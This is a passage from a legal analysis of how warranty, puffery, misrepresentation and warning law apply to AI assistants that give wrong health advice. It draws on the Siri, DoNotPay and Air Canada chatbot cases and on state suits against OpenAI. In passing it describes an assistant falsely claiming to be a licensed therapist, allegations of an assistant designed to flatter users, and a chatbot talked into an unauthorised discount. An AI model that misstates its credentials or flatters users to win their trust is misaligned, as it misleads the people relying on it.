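Thirty years later, the New York Court of Appeals extended the principle to purely financial loss in *Randy Knitwear, Inc. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1962). Cyanamid made a resin meant to stop fabric from shrinking and sold it to fabric mills, which sold treated cloth to Randy Knitwear, a maker of children's clothes. Cyanamid advertised in trade journals and supplied tags stating that the fabric would not "shrink or stretch out of fit". The clothes shrank, and Randy Knitwear claimed more than $208,000.

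Judge Stanley Fuld wrote that merchandising had become "a world of advertising" rather than one of direct contract. In his view, the manufacturer's liability rested on what it had represented, so the type of product and the type of loss should not matter. He also rejected Cyanamid's argument that the mills might have applied the resin badly, because Cyanamid had vouched for the finished fabric.

All seven judges ruled against Cyanamid, but three of them would have limited the ruling to cases like this one, in which the manufacturer had repeated its advertising on tags that traveled with the cloth. If an AI developer supplies a "powered by" badge with an accuracy claim and a deployer displays it in a health app, the badge closely resembles those tags. An accuracy claim in a press release that the deployer never repeated would depend on Fuld's broader reasoning.

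### Notice, and the tort of misrepresentation

Under section 2-607 of the UCC, a buyer loses every remedy if she doesn't notify the seller within a reasonable time after she discovers, or should have discovered, a breach. A short letter is enough. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of this rule to injured consumers suing manufacturers they had not dealt with, because injured people often don't know the rule exists. That exception may not help Mara, who dealt with the developer directly, so she should write to the developer before she sues.

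She could avoid the notice requirement by suing in tort instead. Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes a seller liable for physical harm if it misrepresents an important fact about a product to the public and a consumer justifiably relies on the misrepresentation. The seller is liable even if it was honest and careful, and even if the consumer bought nothing from it. The rule comes largely from *Baxter*. Section 9 of the Restatement (Third) covers fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentations about a product that harm people or property.

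The product need not be defective under either section. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a 13-year-old boy was practicing with a golf training device when the ball hit him in the head. The packaging said "Completely safe ball will not hit player". The California Supreme Court held the makers liable for both misrepresentation and breach of warranty.

This tort has some advantages for Mara over a product liability claim based on the answer itself. She can sue over what the company said to sell the assistant, whereas the mushroom hunters in *Winter* sued over the contents of the book. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. But section 402B applies to "chattels", meaning movable physical property, so the developer would renew its argument that the assistant is a service. Mara would also have to prove reliance, even in a state that no longer requires it for warranties.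 The section doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who lost his deposit would need a different claim.

### Benchmarks, demonstrations and names

Suppose a developer advertises that its model scored 93% on a set of medical licensing questions. That is a statement of fact, but a narrow one. If the model did score 93%, the company delivered what it advertised, even though the assistant was wrong about Mara's medicines. A buyer would have a better claim if the score came from a more expensive version than the one she received, or if the model had seen the questions during training. She would still have to connect the inflated score to her own loss.

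A demonstration video is closer to a sample. The official comments distinguish a sample, which the seller draws from the goods on offer, from a model, which represents goods that are not at hand. The presumption that the goods will match what the buyer was shown is stronger for a sample. A film of the assistant correctly interpreting a blood test resembles a sample in that every subscriber uses the same software, but the software can answer the same question differently the next day. The company may also have filmed ten attempts and used the best. The comments require the seller to draw a sample fairly, and it would be hard to call that selection fair.

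Apple has already faced this question in court over Siri, its voice assistant. Its iPhone 4S commercials showed Siri answering a question about how to play a B minor ninth chord. When one buyer asked how to play an A chord, Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" (Tushnet, 2013, *Siri, does this complaint state a claim?*). A Huffington Post blogger repeated the seven commands in one commercial word for word and got the advertised response to only two on the first try.

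In July 2013 Judge Claudia Wilken of the federal court in Northern California dismissed the buyers' claims but let them try again. On express warranty, she held that they had not identified the exact terms of the promise or the particular advertisements they had relied on. They also had not shown that they gave Apple proper notice of the breach. One buyer sent his letter on the day he filed suit, which was too late. The others sent letters four days before they sued but did not mention them in their complaint, and Wilken rejected their argument that Apple already knew about the problem from news coverage.

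The amended complaint also failed. The appeal concerned consumer statutes and misrepresentation, not warranty. The Ninth Circuit's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016) held 2-1 that product demonstrations did not by themselves promise consistent performance. The buyers had not said how often they expected Siri to work or how often it did. In dissent, Judge Barry Silverman called this "baloney." He wrote that refrigerator sellers don't say in commercials that their product will keep food cold consistently, but a reasonable person understands that it will. He left open whether Apple could later show that an occasional mistake was acceptable.

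The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. Silverman seems right that a demonstration implies some reliability, but his refrigerator example obscures a problem the majority identified. People know roughly how often a refrigerator should work, but they have no such expectation for an assistant's medical answers. A plaintiff today could measure the model's reliability by asking it the advertised question a thousand times.

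An app-store description is in some ways the best evidence for a buyer. The company writes it, the store displays it beside the download button, and the buyer may well read it just before paying. It is an app's closest equivalent to Cyanamid's tags, so even the three cautious judges in *Randy Knitwear* might have accepted it.

A feature's name is less likely to create an express warranty than a claim about its accuracy. "Health", as in OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, describes the feature's subject but not how accurate it is. "Doctor" would imply more about quality. Either name could still help a buyer show what the feature is for, which matters for the implied warranties.

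### Promises the assistant makes about itself

Suppose the assistant tells Mara in her third month, "I am a licensed therapist." Whether this statement can be an express warranty depends on when it was made, who made it and what it was about.

A statement made after the sale may still create an express warranty. Comment 7 says the exact moment of a statement is "not material", and gives the example of a buyer who asks for and receives an extra assurance on taking delivery. The assurance modifies the contract, and the buyer need not pay more for it. Schweitzer notes that not every court follows the comment. Mara can also point out that she renews each month, so a statement in March comes before her payment in April.

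It is harder to show that the statement was the seller's. Under the agency-law doctrine of **apparent authority**, a company is bound when it leads a reasonable person to believe that someone has authority to speak for it, even if that person does not. Software is not a legal person, so strictly it cannot be an agent. But most states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated systems to form contracts without human review. A company that makes sales through software therefore has little basis for arguing that nobody made the promises in those sales.

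The most often cited case here is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book at the regular fare and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. He bought two flights, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

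Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

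*Moffatt* was a case of negligent misrepresentation, not warranty, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had been careless. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should reach the same result through apparent authority, because customers can't know which of a chatbot's promises the business has approved. That argument is weaker in her opening example, in which a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into an 80% discount. Someone who works that hard for a discount has reason to doubt that the firm agreed to it.

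The facts of *Moffatt* also differ greatly from Mara's. The airline used its chatbot to explain its own terms, the chatbot answered before the purchase, and the airline could have checked every answer against a short written policy. A general-purpose assistant answers questions about almost everything, and no company has a policy on most of them. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. American courts also don't have to follow it.

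The most useful limit on express warranties is section 2-313's requirement that a statement relate to the goods. When the assistant says that two medicines are safe together, it is describing the medicines. If that counted as a warranty, the developer would guarantee every sentence the assistant wrote on any subject, and a court is very unlikely to accept that. The statements "I am a licensed therapist" and "I check every answer against a medical database" are different because they describe the assistant. A user might reasonably take the second as information from the company about how its product works.

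Even then, the user's belief must have been reasonable. The claim to a license would be a weak basis for a warranty if she had asked the assistant to play a therapist in a story, or if the screen clearly showed that she was talking to an AI. It would be a stronger basis if the company had named the character "Therapist" and written the claim into its instructions, because the company would have made the statement more or less directly.

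### Implied warranties and a tool with no set purpose

The UCC adds two warranties that don't depend on anything the seller advertised. The warranty of **merchantability**, in section 2-314, requires goods from a merchant who deals in that kind of goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. The warranty of **fitness for a particular purpose**, in section 2-315, applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that she is relying on his skill to choose suitable ones. In the official comment's example, shoes are ordinarily for walking, but a seller who knows that the customer wants to climb mountains warrants that the pair he selects will be suitable for climbing.

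A general-purpose assistant's ordinary purpose is hard to state because it has no single core function. An iPhone's purpose was easier for Wilken to identify. According to Courthouse News, she noted that the buyers had admitted it was "at bottom a phone", and they had not complained about its calls or texts. Apple similarly argued in *Minkler v. Apple Inc*, a suit over its Maps app, that navigation was not the iPhone 5's fundamental purpose. If an assistant's ordinary purpose is only to produce fluent text, almost any assistant is fit for it, but if the purpose is to answer whatever people ask, including medical questions, no assistant would be fully fit.

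A court would probably look at how people use the product and what uses the seller encourages. OpenAI's own figures make it difficult to call health questions an unusual use. But merchantability is a low standard. In Wilken, the buyers had to show that the product lacked "even the most basic degree of fitness". An assistant that answers most drug questions correctly would meet that standard, regardless of what it told Mara.

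Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that AI systems that don't work breach both implied warranties. This argument is persuasive for a product that fails at its only task, but less so for an assistant that does thousands of tasks with varying success. They also describe the remedy as roughly the price of the product, which leaves out the UCC's provision for personal injury.

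The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose suits Mara's complaint better, but the timing is a problem. The seller must have reason to know the buyer's purpose when they make the contract, and Mara asked about her medicines only after she had subscribed. If the sign-up page had asked what she wanted help with, she had ticked "managing my medications", and the company had recommended the $20 plan, her case would closely resemble that of the mountaineer in the shoe shop.

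### Why plaintiffs rarely plead warranty

The Siri case appears to be the only decided warranty claim over an AI assistant, and no court seems to have ruled on one over a modern general-purpose assistant. Buyers have recovered money over AI advertising through other legal claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over improved Siri features that it had promoted with the iPhone 16 and then delayed. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint against Apple Inc* (2026) summarizes the case as violations of false advertising, unfair competition and consumer protection laws. A judge has preliminarily approved the settlement, and Apple denies wrongdoing, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Apple Intelligence False Advertising*.

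Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) puts the settlement at about 11% of the estimated damages for the whole class and notes that there have been few such class actions so far. The buyers in that case had lost part of the price of a phone and had not suffered harm to their health.

Suits over harmful advice have used other legal theories. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, from July 2026, describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and failing to safeguard users. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a similar theory in a later California suit. State officials rely on consumer-protection law. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes one such suit, filed in October. In November,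 California's attorney general sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

Plaintiffs have good reasons for these choices. Consumer statutes let them avoid the dispute over whether an AI assistant is a good or a service. Tort claims can bring punitive damages, which courts rarely award for breach of warranty. In a death case, the family may not know which advertisements the user saw. Developers' terms of service also usually disclaim warranties. Fortnow and Kim found in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that OpenAI's 2023 terms offered even paid services "as is". British claimants face a similar obstacle, and CMS's *LLM let you down?* suggests that some will allege fraud instead, because a contract cannot exclude liability for it.

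Those reasons weigh less in Mara's case. She is alive to testify about what she saw, the advertisement was specific, and she may not be able to prove that the developer was careless. Her lawyer would probably plead warranty alongside the tort claims, since a judge who rejects the warranty claim at the pleading stage will normally let the others continue.

### Mara's two advertisements

Assuming for now that neither advertisement is puffery, "Expert help for every part of life" could be a description, but it is unclear what it describes. It might mean that experts provide the help, which is false, or that the help is as good as an expert's. The phrase may help Mara more under the implied warranties, because a company that offers help with "every part of life" will find it awkward to argue that questions about medicines fall outside the assistant's ordinary purpose.

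The physician advertisement is a statement of fact about the assistant's performance. If Mara read it before she subscribed and it influenced her, it is part of the basis of the bargain under all three approaches. The parties would then dispute what it promised. The developer would say that the advertisement compared overall accuracy. On that reading, one wrong answer would not prove the advertisement false, because physicians also make mistakes. Mara would need an expert to test the assistant and a group of physicians on the same health questions.

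Mara would read the sentence as a promise that the assistant will answer her own question correctly if a competent physician would. On that reading, she needs only a physician to testify that the danger of the combination is well known. The developer's reading fits the word "accurately" better, but hers is closer to what a person asking about two medicines would understand, and a jury could reasonably choose either.

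## Telling a factual claim from puffery

The company's easiest defense to Mara's warranty claim is that nobody takes advertisements literally. If a court treats both advertisements as puffery, she has no express warranty under section 2-313, and her claims for misrepresentation and deceptive advertising will probably fail too.

Most of the leading decisions on puffery come from disputes between competitors. The federal Lanham Act lets one business sue another over false advertising, and businesses can afford to litigate over a slogan. Courts use much the same test when consumers sue.

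### Specific, measurable and capable of being false

An advertisement counts as fact only if it makes a "specific and measurable claim, capable of being proved false". Judge E. Grady Jolly, of the federal appeals court that covers Texas, adopted this test in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000) and described two kinds of puffery. One is a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe". The other is a claim of superiority too vague to be anything but opinion, such as "better pizza".

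The closest precedent for an AI company is the Ninth Circuit's *Cook, Perkiss and Liehe, Inc. v. Northern California Collection Service Inc* (1990). A law firm that collected debts sued a debt-collection agency over an advertisement that complained about lawyers' fees and then announced, "we're the low cost commercial collection experts". The court accepted, for the sake of argument, that the advertisement implied the same services as a lawyer's at a lower price, but still found only puffery. It contrasted an older case about lamps for home movies, in which "far brighter than any lamp ever before offered" was puffery, but a stated 35,000 candle power and ten-hour life could support a legal claim.

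*Cook* also allows a judge to decide at the pleading stage whether a statement is puffery. The law firm wanted to show how readers had understood the advertisement, but Magistrate Claudia Wilken dismissed its claim before it could. She later dismissed the Siri buyers' claims as well.

Plaintiffs have had more success with safety claims. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2015), nineteen taxi companies sued over Uber's advertising. The court dismissed "GOING THE DISTANCE TO PUT PEOPLE FIRST" and "BACKGROUND CHECKS YOU CAN TRUST" as puffery. But Uber had also claimed to be "setting the strictest safety standards possible" and had compared its driver screening with the taxi industry's. The court held that such statements, read together, could persuade a reasonable consumer that an Uber ride was measurably safer than a taxi ride.

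That was only a ruling on the pleadings. *Hauter v. Zogarts*, the golf-trainer case, is firmer authority because it followed a full trial. The California Supreme Court treated the safety promise on the packaging as a factual description of the product and rejected the makers' argument that they had not meant it literally.

The audience also affects whether a claim is puffery. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, explained that it judges an advertisement from the viewpoint of the people it targets. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, while doctors can use their own knowledge to judge a drug advertisement. The collection agency in *Cook* advertised in a credit-information sheet, whose subscribers presumably knew something about collecting debts. A person asking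 an assistant about her symptoms usually can't judge its answers, so she may take the word "expert" more seriously than those subscribers did.

### How a test score can change a slogan

Papa John's had used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." since 1995. Jolly held that the slogan alone was puffery. In later advertisements, the company used the slogan after comparing its fresh-packed tomatoes and filtered-water dough with its rivals' paste and tap water. The details were true, but Pizza Hut had evidence that they made no measurable difference to the pizza, and a jury found the comparisons misleading. Jolly agreed that by supplying reasons, Papa John's had "given definition to the word 'better'", which turned the slogan into a misleading statement of fact.

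Pizza Hut still lost. Because the details were true, it had to show that the misleading impression influenced buyers, and it had no good evidence of that. Papa John's own research had found that 48% of respondents thought Papa John's had better ingredients than other national chains. Jolly gave that finding no weight, because respondents could have formed the belief by eating the pizza.

An AI slogan can gain a definition in the same way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" on the launch page. On the same page, it reported that the model scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations graded against criteria that physicians wrote. The phrase means little by itself, but a reader who sees it next to the score might think testing had shown that the model performs like an expert. The score is only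 the share of available grading points that the model earned, and it includes no comparison with a practicing doctor.

Placement would matter in such a case, because few consumers read a technical appendix, whereas Papa John's put its slogan and the comparisons in the same commercials. If the developer had tested its advertisements with and without the score, and people who saw the score subscribed more often, the buyer would have the evidence that Pizza Hut lacked.

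### Eight statements about assistants

Of the eight statements below, OpenAI's come from its launch pages for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with two exceptions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the comparison with a PhD in the GPT-5 launch presentation. The words "trustworthy and reliable" come from Bernard and Hendrix's account of the state suits, and a court would want to see exactly what OpenAI wrote. The statements from DoNotPay, which sold legal help by chatbot, appear in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* (2025), along with the dates investigators captured them. The rulings are predictions, and the last column gives the best argument against each.

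| Words | What would make them false | Likely ruling | Best counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "passes a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10%" (OpenAI, March 2023) | A lower score, or a lower rank among a fair sample of test takers | Factual | It describes an exam and promises nothing about advice |
| "our best model yet for health-related questions" (OpenAI, August 2025) | An older OpenAI model doing better on the same questions | Factual beside a published score | "Best" is a standard word of puffery |
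| "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" (OpenAI, August 2025) | Experts clearly outperforming the model in their own fields | Puffery alone, possibly factual beside scores | Someone seeking medical help may read "expert-level" as a grade |
| "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Altman, August 2025) | Specialists in one field rating its answers below doctoral standard | Puffery, because "anything" is an obvious exaggeration | "Legitimate" invites listeners to take the comparison seriously |
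| "trustworthy and reliable" (as described in state suits, October 2026) | Errors far more common than the company led users to expect | Puffery alone | Repeated assurances about safety could give the words a measurable meaning |
| "the world's first robot lawyer" (DoNotPay, March 2023) | Inability to do a lawyer's basic tasks | Factual beside a list of those tasks | "Robot" suggests a joke |
| "astonishingly similar – if not more – to what human lawyers do" (DoNotPay, April 2023) | A source other than the newspaper credited | Factual about the source | The comparison itself is an opinion |
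| "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time" (DoNotPay, May 2023) | A document that a court would not enforce | Factual about validity | Validity depends partly on what the user types in |

The bar-exam claim is the easiest to test. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed once, and he put the model below the 69th percentile of people who took the exam in July. OpenAI could defend its figure by explaining which group it used. The two sides would be arguing over evidence, which is how courts handle statements of fact.

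I would expect the most disagreement over "trustworthy and reliable".

The Uber court dismissed "you can trust" as subjective, and "trustworthy" is hardly different. "Reliable" is closer to a factual claim, since anyone can ask an assistant the same question a hundred times and count the wrong answers, but the word doesn't specify how many wrong answers would make the claim false.

### The FTC's case against DoNotPay

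DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months. It advertised that its "AI lawyer" could draft "ironclad" demand letters and sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website attributed the praise quoted in the table to the *Los Angeles Times*. According to the FTC, a high-school student wrote it for a section of the paper's website where young people post their own work.

The service behind these claims was limited. The FTC alleged that a user who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question, then produced a half-page letter. DoNotPay used OpenAI's ChatGPT among other tools, none of them trained on a comprehensive and current body of law. Employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had not employed or retained a lawyer to do so.

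The FTC brought two counts against DoNotPay. The first alleged that the claim that its service operated like a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The second covered claims the agency called false or misleading, including one that the service could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The FTC also said that DoNotPay's chief executive had promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 to stop using the "robot lawyer" line, but that the company kept using it.

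DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed from 2021 through 2023. DoNotPay may not claim that a product performs a professional service like a professional unless it already has competent and reliable evidence, meaning objective tests or studies by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The order covers medical, pharmaceutical and psychological services as well as legal ones. It lasts 20 years and also requires DoNotPay to keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’* reported the settlement. The company replied that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers and involved services it had long since discontinued.

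Because the case settled, no court decided whether "robot lawyer" is puffery, and the order binds only DoNotPay. The case is more useful as a guide to the evidence a company needs before it advertises. In the FTC's view, a company that makes a factual claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, so a company that advertises first and tests later can break the law even if the tests support the claim. If Mara's company never compared its assistant with physicians, the FTC could act on that alone.

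Mara probably could not make the company substantiate its claim. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act. In California, an appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003) that a private plaintiff must prove an advertisement false or misleading and cannot require the advertiser to substantiate it. Mara would have to pay for the tests the company skipped, or obtain any existing test results in discovery.

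### The state suits of October 14, 2026

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They share counsel, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted.

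The states' main charge is that OpenAI's safety claims were unfounded. To support it, they allege that OpenAI kept up an appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, its age ratings and a pledge of computing power for safety research that it did not fulfill. They also allege that it designed the assistant to flatter users and imitate compassion so that people would trust it. The separate reliability allegation is broader and, on the reasoning in the Uber case, probably weaker. The computing pledge is easier to check than the general claims about safety or reliability, but the states would have to show that ordinary users cared about it.

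In an example similar to Mara's case, Iowa's petition cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Iowa also alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings.

The states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

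OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are ahead of those in many other AI products, pointing to parental controls and break reminders, and added that "no system can be perfect". Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI made these statements in public, not in answers filed in court, and they don't settle whether its earlier claims about safety were accurate.

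### Deception and warranty compared

According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Advertising Basics*, the FTC calls a misleading statement deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choices. Many state statutes follow the same pattern, so an attorney general usually doesn't have to find a particular buyer who relied on the advertisement. A private plaintiff often must prove that she relied on it, as in California, even where a warranty claim wouldn't require that proof.

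A deception claim can also succeed when the advertisement is literally true. A company that truthfully advertises a 93% exam score may still have deceived buyers if it knew that the model often failed on drug interactions and left that out. Papa John's advertising about its tomatoes raises the same kind of problem.

Neither kind of claim generally requires intent to deceive, but intent can affect the penalty. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in the suit it filed against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida's statute reserves that penalty for willful violations, which include those the company should have known were deceptive.

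The remedies differ most for someone like Mara, who could recover her $300,000 on a warranty claim but perhaps only her $20 a month under a statute like California's.

### Whether the rule rewards exaggeration

A leading treatise on torts, which Jolly quoted, described puffery as a seller's license to "lie his head off", provided that the lies stay vague. On this view, a company that carefully reports 91% accuracy takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by promising a genius in every pocket. Marketing departments would learn to prefer vague claims, and buyers would get less information.

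The usual reply is that buyers discount sellers' praise. They know every pizza chain claims to be the best, so the claim misleads almost nobody, and competitors can answer with their own boasts. An earlier decision from Jolly's court warned that if every boast were a statement of fact, "the advertising industry would have to be liquidated in short order". A developer could also argue that a rule against enthusiastic advertising would mostly lead to longer disclaimers.

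Courts rarely check whether buyers actually discount sellers' praise. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, argues that judges' assertions about what consumers disregard are mostly unsupportable. She would still keep the puffery doctrine, but on the ground that some claims are too hard for a court to evaluate as true or false. That rationale suits AI advertising better, because an expert can compare an assistant's medical answers with those of physicians, whereas no trial can establish which pizza is better. Once such comparisons are routine, "expert-level" looks less like a matter of taste.

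The discounting argument also depends on experience with the product. People have eaten a lot of pizza, but few can check a hundred medical answers. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), issued when the FTC announced its case against DoNotPay, criticized businesses that exploit "media hype and consumer unfamiliarity with this new technology". It also insisted that AI companies should face the same standard of honesty as everyone else. The two points are consistent because the ordinary standard already accounts for what the audience knows.

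### "Expert help" and "as accurately as a physician"

"Expert help for every part of life" is probably puffery. It gives no measure of expertise, "every part of life" is an obvious exaggeration, and *Cook* rejected a claim based on the word "experts". Mara's best response is that she is a consumer asking about her health, and that many of the slogan's readers were people like her. A judge might let a jury consider that argument, but she should not count on it.

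"Answers health questions as accurately as a physician" is probably a statement of fact, because a test could compare the assistant's accuracy with physicians' and prove the claim false. The company would cite *Cook*, where an implied comparison with lawyers was puffery. But that comparison was about general service and low cost, and readers had to infer it, while Mara's company stated its comparison explicitly. The company could also argue that "a physician" is too vague, since a specialist and a tired resident will give different answers. An expert could address this by testing a representative group of doctors, and the company itself chose the comparison.

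The physician claim might also turn the slogan into a factual claim. If both appeared in one advertisement, a reasonable viewer could take "expert help" to mean help as accurate as a doctor's, just as Papa John's viewers learned what "better" meant. In Mara's case they appeared in separate advertisements, so she would have to show that the company ran them as a single campaign and that she saw both. The company's admission of mistakes under the chat box doesn't turn the physician claim into puffery, though the company will argue that the admission corrected any false impression.

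## Judging whether the warnings were adequate

The line under Mara's chat box says the assistant can make mistakes. The company will cite it against every claim she brings, but it matters most to a claim for inadequate warning, which doesn't depend on any advertisement. Mara would argue that the company knew its assistant sometimes gets drug questions wrong, and should have told her so in a way that would have led her to ask a pharmacist.

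### When a company has to warn

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product has a warning defect only if the risk was foreseeable and the lack of a reasonable warning makes the product "not reasonably safe". California's more detailed standard jury instruction for strict liability requires the plaintiff to prove that the product had a risk known or knowable at the time of sale, that the risk was a substantial danger in foreseeable use, that ordinary consumers would not have recognized it, and that the company failed to warn of it adequately. To establish causation, the plaintiff must also prove that a better warning would have made a difference.

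The words "known or knowable" come from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Panelli, 1991), in which a shipyard electrician sued asbestos makers over his lung disease. The California Supreme Court let the makers present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. Without that defense, it reasoned, a manufacturer would in effect insure everyone who used its product. But if the risk was knowable, a maker cannot escape strict liability by showing that a reasonable company would also have given no warning, which is a defense only to negligence. *Carlin v. Superior Court* (Mosk, 1996) later applied the same rule to prescription drugs.

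Mara's developer would probably say it could not have known that the model would get this pair of medicines wrong. Whether that defense works depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. If the risk is that the assistant gives wrong answers about drug interactions, any developer that tested its model knew about it. Even the narrower risk was arguably knowable, because the company could have tested the model on a published list of dangerous pairs.

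A company does not have to warn of obvious dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. Developers can argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. Many users do, but they can't tell from that alone which answers to doubt, and a false answer about two medicines can read exactly like a true one. The argument is stronger against trained users. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California ruled against an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled the toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated, because people in his trade knew or should have known of the danger. A pharmacist who relied on the assistant would face the same defense.

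*Winter*, the mushroom case, is another obstacle, at least to a negligence claim. The mushroom hunters argued that the publisher, Putnam, should have warned readers that it had not checked the book. The Ninth Circuit replied that Putnam had no duty to guarantee the book's contents, so it did not need to warn readers that it had not guaranteed them. But Putnam knew no more about the book's accuracy than its readers did, whereas a developer has its own test results.

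### What makes a warning adequate

In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a 14-month-old boy died after drinking furniture polish. The label warned in large letters that the polish was combustible. The directions for use, in smaller type, included a warning that it "may be harmful" if swallowed, though a small amount could kill a child. His mother had read the first warning but not the directions, because she already knew how to polish furniture. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld a verdict against the makers. It held that a warning must be prominent enough to reach the user and strong enough to match the danger.

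Courts also expect a warning to identify the danger, explain how to avoid it, and reach the user while she can still act on it. These standards leave a lot to the jury's judgment. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* notes that there are no objective criteria for adequacy, and that jurors often conclude a warning must have been inadequate because someone got hurt.

The same appeals court set a limit in *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999). Hood removed the guards from his new saw, despite labels on the saw and warnings in the manual against running it without them. The blade flew off and injured him. He argued that the warnings should have said the blade could come loose. The court disagreed, because the instruction was clear and a label describing every possible accident would be too long for anyone to read.

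That concern about length applies to warnings generally. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that a warning costs almost nothing to add, so leaving one out can nearly always look careless afterward, but too many warnings confuse users or lead them to stop reading. This risk is high for a general-purpose assistant, which could attach the same caveat to a recipe and a question about chest pain.

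### Warnings after the sale

A company may also have to warn people who already have its product. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), which not every state follows, requires a warning when a reasonable seller would give one. This duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, can identify the people in danger, and can reach them with a warning they can use. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort.

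An AI developer usually has an email address for each user and a record of their conversations, whereas the maker of a lawn mower often doesn't know who owns its mowers. If the developer learned that its model had been giving false answers about a class of medicines, it could find the people who had asked about them and write to them. It would have to search private health conversations to do this, and a court would weigh that loss of privacy. A notice in the app to all users would avoid the search but would be easier to ignore.

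### A warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Under the Restatement (Second), a seller could assume that users would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The Restatement (Third) rejects that approach. If a company could reasonably have designed the danger out of its product, a warning is not enough.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A tire exploded and injured a mechanic who had mounted it on a wheel half an inch too wide, despite a picture label on the tire warning against it. He still won, because the company could have used a safer design for the edge of the tire that grips the wheel. The introductory text of the European Union's new product liability directive similarly provides that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

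Mara's claim over the missing database check could therefore survive even if the company had warned her adequately. She can also still argue, if a jury decides that the check was impractical, that the company should have warned her that it had not made one.

### The learned intermediary rule

Developers would like to be covered by the **learned intermediary rule**, under which the maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn only the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor knows the patient, understands the technical warning and decides whether the drug is worth the risk. The patient cannot get the drug without that decision. The Restatement (Third) makes an exception when the maker has reason to know that no health professional will be in a position to protect the patient, as in some mass vaccination programs.

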